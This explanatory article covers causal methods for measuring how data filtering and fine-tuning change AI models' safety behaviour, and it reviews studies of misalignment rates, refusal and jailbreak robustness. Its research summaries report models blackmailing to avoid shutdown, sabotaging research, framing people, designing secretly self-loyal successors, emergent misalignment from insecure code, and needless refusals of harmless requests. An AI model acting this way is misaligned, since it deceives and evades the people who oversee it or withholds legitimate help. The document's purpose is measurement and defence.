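# Choosing training experiments to measure how interventions change AI model behaviour

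## What is the average effect of a training intervention?

A training intervention is a deliberate change to how developers train an AI model, such as filtering certain documents out of the training data or adding a stage of training on new examples. Its average effect is the change it produces in a model's behaviour, averaged over the models to which developers might apply it. Estimating this effect requires experiments in which every data point is a trained model, and training models is expensive. Active causal methods try to train fewer models by using earlier results to choose which one to train next. Most of the concepts come from medicine and economics, where the experimental unit is a patient or a worker, and they apply to model training with some adjustments.

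### How a model gets its safety score

A language model starts as a network of numerical weights with random values. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet a reliable assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further, either on example conversations or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. To measure safety, developers then give the finished model a fixed set of test prompts, many of which request harmful help, and a person or another language model grades each response. A typical safety outcome is the share of responses graded harmful.

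A run is one complete training of one model, with its evaluation. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large run, with pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs. The company reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those two figures don't show what the refusal rate would have been with a different data filter. Finding out directly would take another run, but *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can often afford to train a model only once at this scale.

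### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes. For one run in a fixed context, meaning everything about the run except the intervention, such as model size, base model and data recipe, let Y(1) be the safety outcome if the developers apply the intervention and Y(0) the outcome if they don't. The causal effect for that run is Y(1) − Y(0). If 20% of responses would be harmful with a filter and 30% without it, the effect is −10 percentage points. But the developers train the model either with the filter or without it, so they observe only one of these numbers. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) follows the statistician Paul Holland in calling this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding (2023) illustrates it with a table that has a row for each unit and a column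 for each potential outcome, where the experimenter observes only half the cells.

Ding states two assumptions that the notation leaves implicit. The first is that one run's outcome does not depend on which other runs received the intervention. This is usually safe to assume for separate training runs, but it fails if one model writes training data for another. The second is that the intervention is single and well defined. A filter that removes 1% of documents and one that removes 10% are different interventions, so a data set that records both as "filtered" has no single Y(1).

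Developers can train the same configuration again without the filter, whereas a patient who took a drug cannot go back and not take it. Strictly speaking, the second run is a new unit, because chance affects the initial weights and the order of the data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) documents how far models trained the same way can diverge. The pair therefore gives Y(1) for one run and Y(0) for a similar run. Five model sizes, six data recipes and four fine-tuning methods make 120 contexts, so covering each context once with the intervention and once without would take 240 runs, before any repeats.

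### The average depends on the population

Let x stand for a context. The effect in that context is the expected difference between the two potential outcomes, where the expectation averages over the random variation between runs:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

The average effect is a weighted mean of these:

τ = Σ w(x) τ(x), with weights w(x) that add up to 1.

The contexts and their weights make up the target population. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) gives the general version, which replaces the sum with an integral for contexts that vary continuously.

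An average effect can depend as much on its weights as on the individual effects. In the invented example below, a data filter reduces harmful responses in small models and slightly increases them in large ones.

| Context | Harmful without filter | Harmful with filter | Effect (points) | Weight, mostly small models | Weight, mostly large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 20% | −10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
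| Large model | 18% | 22% | +4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average effect (points) | | | | −7.2 | +1.2 |

The filter's average effect depends on the mix of models. It reduces harmful behaviour by 7.2 points in a population of mostly small models and increases it by 1.2 points in a population of mostly large ones.

Such reversals do occur, at least for outcomes other than safety. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of several sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. For their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered sets beat the raw sample, and more training looked unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw sample overtook all five after enough training. The outcome was loss, the error in predicting text,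 and harmful behaviour may not follow the same pattern. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers milder evidence on safety. Its experiments added pro-alignment synthetic documents to the pretraining data and tested whether also filtering out existing discussion of AI helped. Filtering helped marginally in most settings but not in continued pretraining, where developers pretrain an existing model further.

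So somebody has to choose the population, as Li and colleagues stress. They also cite the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's warning that the available data often represent no natural population. A laboratory's archive of past runs is one example. It will tend to hold many small runs because they are cheap, so an average over it mostly describes small models, whether or not anyone plans to deploy one.

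The average effect is easy to confuse with the effect in one context and with the effect among runs that received the intervention. Suppose a laboratory has made 100 runs, 50 small and 50 large, and the effects are those in the table. The average effect over all 100 runs is −3 points. The effect in one context is −10 points for a small model and +4 for a large one, and a developer deciding whether to filter the data for a single large model needs only the +4. The effect among runs that received the intervention depends on which runs those were. If the laboratory filtered the data for 45 of the small models and 5 of the large ones, that effect is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 4 = −8.6 points. This measures how much good the filtering has done so far, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the laboratory filtered the data for every run.

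### Assigned runs and logged runs

An effect is identifiable if the data, together with some stated assumptions, determine a single value for it. The assumptions are mild when the experimenter assigns the intervention. If a coin toss decides which of the 100 runs get the filter, the filtered and unfiltered groups contain the same mix of contexts apart from chance. The filtered runs will then average about 21% harmful responses and the unfiltered ones about 24%, so the difference will be close to the true effect of −3 percentage points. The coin toss ensures that which runs get the intervention is unrelated to their potential outcomes, a property König and colleagues call exchangeability. They also require positivity, which means that every option of interest has some chance of occurring. An experimenter who never filters the data of a large model can learn what filtering does to large models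 only by extrapolation.

In a developer's logs of past runs, the intervention was not assigned at random. For example, the laboratory that filtered 45 small models and 5 large ones averaged 20.2% harmful responses in its filtered runs and 19.2% in its unfiltered runs. The filter therefore appears to increase harmful responses by 1 percentage point, when its true average effect over those runs is a reduction of 3 points. Model size is a confounder because it influenced both the decision to filter and the outcome.

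Ding gives a medical case with the same structure. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive puncture in 83%, yet surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Surgery looked worse overall because it was used mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. The bias gets worse when whoever assigns the treatment has good judgement. Ding simulates 500 patients, a treatment that is harmful on average (mean effect about −0.5), and a doctor who knows each patient's effect in advance and treats only those it won't harm. Comparing treated with untreated patients then gives an estimated effect of +2.17, whereas assigning treatment by coin toss gives −0.55. A developer who correctly guesses which models will benefit from a filter, and applies it to those, creates the same kind of bias.

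If the log records model size, an analyst can compare small models with small and large with large, and recover both effects in the table. The analyst cannot do this for causes that nobody recorded. König and colleagues highlight calendar time. Newer model families reach a given benchmark score with less computation, which looks like a benefit of newer architectures, but developers have also been tuning their training data towards benchmark tasks over the same years. Publication also distorts the record, because some laboratories test many variants in private and release the best score. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a statistical study of released models, acknowledges that variants which perform poorly may never appear in the record. Logged data alone cannot show that exchangeability holds; that requires an experiment or outside knowledge of how the runs came about.

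### Data mixtures as treatments

A training intervention can have more than two possible values. For example, developers choose what proportion of the pretraining data comes from each source, such as books, code and forums. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the vector of proportions as the treatment A, the data sources and training context as the covariates X, and the trained model's performance as the outcome Y. Each possible mixture a has its own potential outcome Y(a), and the average effect of moving from mixture a′ to mixture a is E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]. Filtering and deduplication fit the same scheme because they also change the distribution of the training text, sometimes unintentionally. A toxicity filter, for instance, may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect.

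Retraining for every candidate mixture is infeasible, so Frauen and colleagues propose a model that predicts performance from the mixture's proportions. They offer this as a research direction and report no mixture experiments. Their framing contributes an order of work, in which an analyst first asks whether the data could reveal the effect at all and only then how to estimate it. If a biased model grades the responses, for instance, grading more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

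In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something close to the proposal for fine-tuning data. They trained 512 small models, each with half a billion parameters, and drew the proportions of five kinds of data at random for every run. They then estimated how changing each proportion affects performance, given the characteristics of the data pool. Because the draws did not depend on the pool or the results, exchangeability holds by design.

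### Measuring an effect and searching for a recipe

Tang and colleagues also wanted to use the estimates to pick a good mixture for a model with 7 billion parameters. Searching for the best recipe requires different runs from measuring an average effect.

In the filter example, a developer searching for the lowest rate of harmful responses would soon drop the small unfiltered model, which has the highest rate in the table at 30%. Someone measuring the average effect over mostly small models must estimate that 30% as precisely as the small filtered model's 20%, because the effect is the difference between them. If each run has random noise with variance σ², the difference between the mean of n₁ filtered runs and the mean of n₀ unfiltered runs has variance σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₀. A search that tries the unfiltered model only once leaves n₀ at 1, so the variance stays above σ² however many filtered runs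 follow.

The goal also changes how to read a finished study. Mohri and colleagues ranked their data sets by the lowest loss that any model size and any length of training could reach, and the unfiltered sample came first. That ranking identifies the best recipe, but an average over small, briefly trained models from the same experiments would favour filtering.

Song, Mak and Wu (2023), in *ACE*, a method for choosing expensive experiments one at a time, use separate formulas for the two goals. To estimate an average effect, their method picks the experiment that most reduces the variance of the estimate. To find the individuals who benefit most, it favours candidates with a high predicted benefit and adds a bonus for uncertainty. They had clinical trials, online experiments and marketing in mind, but the procedure for the average effect transfers to training runs if configurations take the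 place of people. It starts from a handful of runs with the intervention and a handful without, and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the runs already made. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of any configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction; Song and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which assume that similar configurations give similar outcomes.
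2. Score every candidate run, meaning every available context with the intervention and without it, by how much its result should reduce the uncertainty about the average effect over the target population.
3. Train and evaluate the model with the highest score.
4. Update the data with the new result and return to the first step, until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Runs chosen this way are no longer randomized. Tang and colleagues advise making weaker causal claims from estimates when an experimenter chose the mixtures based on earlier results. The scoring rule uses only recorded information, so it doesn't introduce the hidden common causes that bias a developer's logs. But it picks contexts for how informative they are, rarely in proportion to their weight in the target population. A plain comparison of the filtered and unfiltered runs can therefore miss the average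 effect. The surrogate model has to predict the results for contexts that nobody ran, and the estimate is only as accurate as those predictions.

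## What have experiments on data filtering and fine-tuning measured so far?

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a training intervention by training models in two or more arms and subtracting one arm's outcome from another's. An arm is a group of runs with the same version of the intervention, and the comparison arm goes without it. Researchers mostly pick the configurations by hand, and cost limits how many they can test. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the price *Alignment Pretraining* assumes. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, so researchers can afford more arms and more repeats.

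### Filtering the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about AI systems makes a model behave worse when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The researchers trained four main versions of one model on about 550 billion tokens each, with the last 50 billion in midtraining, a shorter stage with higher-quality text. The comparison model was trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered model, a blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as discussing AI, and the researchers replaced that data with other documents from the same corpus to keep the total length constant. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

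The researchers measured how often each model chose the misaligned option on 4,174 two-option questions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned option is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model itself. On questions drawn from articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. These synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, so the researchers also held out 1,503 questions from textbooks, for which they wrote no documents. On those questions, the rate was 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered model, and 6% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs had the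 same 40% rate as the unfiltered model, so the increase from those documents did not carry over to new scenarios.

The published standard errors on these rates are two points or less, but they come from asking each question in eight ways (four wordings, each with the two answers in both orders), so they only measure how much one trained model's score depends on phrasing. Each arm had a single run, so we don't know how much the score would change if the researchers trained the model again. Adding text throughout pretraining also reshuffled the rest of the data, so the arms differed in data order as well as in their documents. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be an accident of data order, but the 6-point rise from documents about badly behaved AIs is much less secure.

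That rise also reversed after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all the models in the same way, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. With no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned option 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. When the researchers added such documents during midtraining only, the rate after fine-tuning was 45%. The same kind of document therefore lowered misalignment by 8 points or raised it by 10, depending on when the researchers added it.

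Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, varied the size of the model instead. They wanted to know whether filtering can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, but their models were too small to show any, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They compared unfiltered data with three filters:

- a document filter, which drops every document that a classifier flags as medical;
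- loss masking, which lets the model read flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them;
- token removal, which also replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder.

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more data. The main outcome was loss on medical text, which Rathi and Radford convert into a compute slowdown. This is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for the document filter and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew.

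An average slowdown over all the models would therefore depend almost entirely on the weight given to the largest. The design also cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data, since the two grew together. Its advantage over a single pair of models is that a chance fluctuation in one run would tend to stand out from the trend across sizes.

Rathi and Radford also measured a safety outcome. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, and repeated this with three seeds. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests hardly more often. The model trained with the document filter refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Only the refusal training was repeated, so the variation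 between seeds doesn't include chance variation from pretraining.

### Editing the data and retraining from a checkpoint

Researchers can study pretraining data with less compute by repeating only part of the training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They edited the next batch of documents, trained on it for 150 or 500 steps, and compared the result with a model that had trained on the original batch.

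One experiment looked at simple facts, such as the capital of France, that the model had just learned to state. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the batch) reduced accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed at least 30 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half removed the learning entirely, but meant changing 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the effect was specific to the targeted facts. In another experiment, swapping "he" and "she" in documents about stereotyped professions reduced the model's gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

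Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition five times in the experiments on facts and three times in the others. Even runs with the same starting point and the same data in the same order gave different results, which they attributed to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. For the multiple-choice experiments, they selected questions that the original run had just started to answer correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction. When they repeated the training on unedited data, mean accuracy was only 78% to 90%, depending on the model and the question set. Comparing the edited runs with the original run, instead of with these repeat runs, would have counted this loss of 10 to 22 percentage points as an effect of the edits.

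Removing the documents most relevant to the questions lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 41.5 points compared with the repeated runs. The large effects are clear, but the 95% confidence interval for the smallest includes zero. In that comparison, the two arms averaged 89.8% and 86.0%, with standard deviations between runs of 0.8 and 2.8 points. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8²/3 + 2.8²/3), or about 1.7 points. The interval is wide relative to this standard error because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

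These edits also covered only short windows within the first 6,000 steps of pretraining. The model might relearn the facts from later documents, so the effect on the model a developer would release could be much smaller.

### Choosing and rewriting fine-tuning data

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers can repeat a whole grid of configurations. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) tests whether rules for choosing training examples, which developers use to save computation, also change a model's behaviour. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on subsets of a pool of about 300,000 examples. They compared five rules. One chose examples at random, and three others favoured examples the model predicts badly ("loss-based"), well-written responses ("quality-based") or varied topics. The fifth, their own, kept the mix of response styles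 close to that of the full pool. They tested each rule at four budgets (1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the pool) with three seeds per budget, for a total of 60 runs.

Random selection is a good baseline here because it uses the same number of tokens and, on average, keeps the pool's mix of examples. At the 10% budget, models trained on random subsets refused 81.2% of harmful requests. Loss-based selection lowered this to 76.9% and quality-based selection raised it to 85.1%, although the two differed by less than one point in task accuracy. Quality-based selection also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 14.4%. Refusals were about 1.5 times as common in its subsets as in the full pool, which is a plausible explanation for both increases.

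The uncertainty is harder to judge because Zeng and colleagues describe a significance test for each behaviour, but their main results give the spread between seeds only for task accuracy. They also combine eight behaviours into a drift score, which their formula defines as the distance from the random arm in units of the standard deviation between seeds. Loss-based selection has a drift score of 0.42. If all eight behaviours have a weight of one, none can have moved by more than 0.42 standard deviations, so a fall of 4.3 points in refusals implies a standard deviation of at least 10 points. With three runs in each arm, the difference between two arms would then have a standard error of about 8 points, unless using the same seeds in both arms cancelled much of the noise. Either the refusal results could easily be due to chance, or the published scores use a different scale from the formula.

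The drift also shrank as the budget grew, from 0.52 to 0.25 for quality-based selection. This is expected, because a subset with a quarter of the pool has to resemble the pool more closely than one with a hundredth. The effect of a selection rule therefore depends on the budget, much as the effect of token removal depends on model size.

The results above all come from one base model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four, from three developers and with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to change how often a model abstains, meaning it declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they computed influence scores, which estimate how much the behaviour would change if training gave an example slightly more weight. They then took the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking and deleted them, doubled their weight,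 or rewrote their responses. All runs for a given model started from that base model and saw the data in the same order. As a further comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made all four models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. These shifts varied in size and timing. Some were large early in training and then faded, while others kept growing, so the measured effect depends on when training stops. Luo and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that an effect's direction holds across base models, but they do not average its size over any stated population of models.

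An earlier study found that models given a goal in a fictional scenario sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 on various data sets and measured its misalignment rate, averaged over scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They chose models whose pretraining finished before the scenarios became public, so the models could not have read about the test.

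Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A data set in which the model advises users about their own dilemmas did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Claude had rewritten each response in that data set to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without this step the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles together with stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

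Kutasov and colleagues refer to error bars but don't say how many training runs are behind each figure. They also tried many data sets in search of a good recipe, and the 3% comes from the best of several sets of instructions for producing the responses. The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low, so a new run with the same instructions would probably score somewhat worse. The fall from 22% to 3% is much larger than this bias is likely to be, but the bias matters more when ranking recipes that score within a few points of each other.

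### The effect depends on the test

Training on scenarios that resemble the test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas similar to the evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without those dilemmas. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, the advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment.

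In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of the problem. Earlier research showed that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad examples with benign ones. The team fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They used three seeds for most mixes and six for those with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each.

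The remedy worked on this standard test. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard test | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard test | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
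|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The differences between the two tests are far larger than any change that extra seeds could make. The outcome is an average over prompts, so these differences mean that it needs weights, just as the average over contexts does. If one prompt in ten contained such a cue, the 20% mix would give GPT-4o a misalignment rate of a little over 2% on questions like these. If half did, the rate would be about 11%. The standard test gives cued prompts a weight of zero. Combining the questions also hides differences between them. On one question, GPT-4o gave fewer misaligned answers once the share of insecure code passed a certain level, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

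Another remedy is to fine-tune on benign data afterwards. After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The benign fine-tuning did reduce misalignment, but the exact ratio is uncertain because, with three seeds and 800 answers per seed, 0.41% is only about ten answers.

Dubiński and colleagues also show that whether training data appear safe can depend on the base model. They trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on data in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. With a prompt that imitated this framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven seeds, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

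Researchers trained ten GPT-4.1 models on data that can lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler, and added an instruction meant to prevent this. The instruction failed in one model, so they excluded that model from their tests of how other prompts bring the persona back. The averages from those tests therefore describe only the nine models in which the instruction had already worked. A developer deciding whether to use the instruction needs the average over all ten.

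### Which average effects do these designs identify?

The researchers set the intervention themselves in all these experiments, so confounding is not the main concern. Each comparison estimates the effect in the context where it was run, with noise from the individual runs, but does not measure the effect in other contexts.

Of the pretraining studies, *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to measuring an average over several contexts. The researchers trained eight models, with and without the filter under each of four schedules for adding documents about well-behaved AIs, so they tested the filter in four contexts. The table gives rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, and the last column repeats the comparison after fine-tuning, with no system prompt.

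| When the model saw documents about well-behaved AIs | Unfiltered | Filtered | Effect of filter (points) | Effect after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 30.9% | −13.8 | −4.1 |
| Throughout training | 9.2% | 4.2% | −5.0 | +2.4 |
| In midtraining only | 6.0% | 2.3% | −3.7 | −3.8 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 2.8% | +1.9 | −3.3 |
| Average with equal weights | | | −5.2 | −2.2 |

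The headline comparison of 45% with 31% is in the first row and is the largest of the eight effects. With equal weights, the average effect is less than half as large before fine-tuning and only about 2 points after it. Equal weights were chosen only for convenience, and the average obscures the result in the fourth row, where the filter appears to do slight harm before fine-tuning and to help after it.

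Noise is also a problem, because each cell is a single run. If repeated runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 3 points, the effect in each row would have a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and the average of the four rows would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The first row before fine-tuning would then clearly differ from zero, the average of −5.2 would differ less clearly, and the average of −2.2 would not clearly differ at all. The assumed 3 points could be far off, and we can't check it with only one run per cell.

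The other designs leave similar gaps. The grid by Zeng and colleagues allows an average over four budgets, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues could average over four base models, but they didn't sample those models from a defined population. Rathi and Radford measured how the effect grows with model size, which is useful for prediction, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Pooling the studies wouldn't help much either, because one measures choices between two options, another measures loss on medical text, and a third measures the rate of blackmail in a story.

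How much this matters depends on how much of the target population the tested contexts cover. If they carry a share W of the weight, the average effect is

τ = W × (effect in tested contexts) + (1 − W) × (effect in untested contexts).

Suppose a filter lowers misalignment by 14 points in contexts that carry a tenth of the weight in the average. If its effect elsewhere could be anything from −14 to +5 points, the average effect could be anything from −14 to about +3. Narrowing that range would require runs in other contexts or a defensible way to predict their results, because more seeds in the tested contexts would hardly help.

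| Study | Arms | Contexts | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Unfiltered, filtered, added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs; 11 data mixes in all | One model size (6.9 billion parameters); four schedules for the filter comparison | 1 |
| Rathi and Radford | Unfiltered, document filter, loss masking, token removal | Sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters; one corpus | 3 for refusal training, at the largest size only |
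| Nadkarni and colleagues | Original batch, edited batches | Two sizes; short windows early in pretraining | 5 for facts, 3 for gender bias and multiple-choice questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Mixes with 0% to 100% insecure code; later benign training; reframed training prompts | Mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; tests with and without cues | 3 or 6 for mixes, 3 for later benign training, 7 to 10 for several reframed prompts |
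| Zeng and colleagues | Five selection rules, including random choice | One base model; four budgets | 3 |
| Luo and colleagues | Unmodified data; deletion, doubled weight or rewriting, for influential and random examples | Four base models | One fixed data order; several random sets of examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues | No extra training; several fine-tuning data sets | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models | Not stated |

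## How much do safety results vary between runs of the same recipe?

Two models trained with the same recipe rarely get the same score on a safety test, because chance affects pretraining, fine-tuning and the test itself. Most experiments on data filtering and fine-tuning have only one to three runs per arm. To judge whether their smaller effects are real, we need to know how much replicates (runs of the same configuration with different seeds) differ.

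### Where the variation comes from

A simple model writes the measured outcome of a run as a sum:

Y = μ(x) + a τ(x) + B + F + R + J

Here μ(x) is the expected outcome in context x without the intervention, a is 1 for runs with the intervention and 0 for runs without it, and τ(x) is the effect in that context. The other four terms are errors, and each requires a different kind of repetition.

| Term | Source | What averages it out |
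|---|---|---|
| B, pretraining run | Initial weights, order of the data, rounding differences in the hardware | More pretraining runs |
| F, fine-tuning seed | Order of the fine-tuning examples | More fine-tuning runs, on the same base model or on new ones |
| R, response sampling | The model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways | More responses or more prompts |
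| J, judge error | Inconsistent grading, or grading that is too strict or too lenient throughout | More grading removes the inconsistency but not the bias |

If the errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose a developer pretrains n_B base models from one configuration, fine-tunes each with n_F seeds and samples n_R responses to every prompt. Leaving the judge aside, the mean outcome then has variance

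σ_B²/n_B + σ_F²/(n_B n_F) + σ_R²/(n_B n_F n_R),

where σ_R² is the variance from sampling when each prompt gets one response. The first term contains only n_B. A million responses from one model make R negligible and leave B and F exactly as they were.

Judge bias cancels between two arms only if the judge makes the same errors in both. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that common measures of misalignment are sensitive to the judge, the questions and the thresholds.

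### 150 models from 25 data recipes

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, provides the fullest measurement of these terms for a safety outcome. The team started from 75 public base models with 1 billion parameters each, covering 25 pretraining data recipes with three pretraining seeds per recipe. The recipes differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication, so each is a training intervention. The team fine-tuned every base model twice, producing 150 models. Both runs used the same data, which included safety examples, and differed only in the seed that sets the order of the examples.

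Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. Each prompt contains a harmful request within text meant to get past a model's refusal training. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. The outcome is the mean non-refusal rate, so a higher number means a less safe model.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
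| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 |

Sampling adds a standard deviation of only 0.15 points because each model gave about 64,000 responses. By these estimates, about half of the variance between models comes from the recipe and the rest from chance.

The intervals are wide, so the recipe could account for anywhere from an eighth to more than two thirds of the variance. The data also do not establish that the pretraining run matters more than the fine-tuning seed. One recipe is an outlier, with a non-refusal rate of 66% when the next highest is 58%. The recipe's share of the variance could easily have been smaller in a different selection of recipes without such an outlier.

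The shares of variance also depend on the judge. Correcting the first judge's scores with human labels for about 400 responses lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. The shares in the table include this correction, and they hardly differ from the uncorrected shares of 51%, 31% and 18%. This is only mildly reassuring, because the correction multiplies every model's score by nearly the same factor and so could not have changed the shares much. With a second judge, the shares changed to 23% for the recipe, 49% for the pretraining run and 28% for the fine-tuning seed. On harmless prompts, where the first judge counted needless refusals, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance. The shares in the table may therefore not carry over to another outcome or another judge.

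Chang and colleagues also calculated how often comparing one model from each of two recipes would rank the recipes differently from their six-model averages. This happened in 23.4% of comparisons overall. The rate was 45%, close to chance, when the averages were less than one point apart, and 0.6% when they were at least eight points apart.

### What a new pretraining run changes

The prompts a model fails on vary differently between runs than its average does. For each pair of models, the team correlated non-refusal rates across prompts after removing sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 for two fine-tuned copies of the same base model, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs of the same recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. Most of the drop appeared with a new pretraining run, even when the recipe stayed the same.

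A new fine-tuning seed mostly makes a model slightly more or less likely to answer any request, while a new pretraining run also changes which requests it answers. Some of these prompt-level differences cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts. They would cancel less over a few dozen, so a small test set should show larger differences between pretraining runs than the 2.7 points in the table.

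Fixing the seed does not prevent this. The team pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. In a separate probe of such runs, the weights differed after the first training step, probably because of the kind of GPU noise that Nadkarni and colleagues found. By the end of pretraining, each rerun's weights were about 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. After fine-tuning, models from runs that shared a seed correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe. So if a developer pretrains with and without a filter from the same seed, the two models will still differ partly because of run-to-run variation.

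Fine-tuning is much more repeatable. When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models again from the same base models with the same seeds, but divided the work differently among GPUs, each model's non-refusal rate changed by less than one point.

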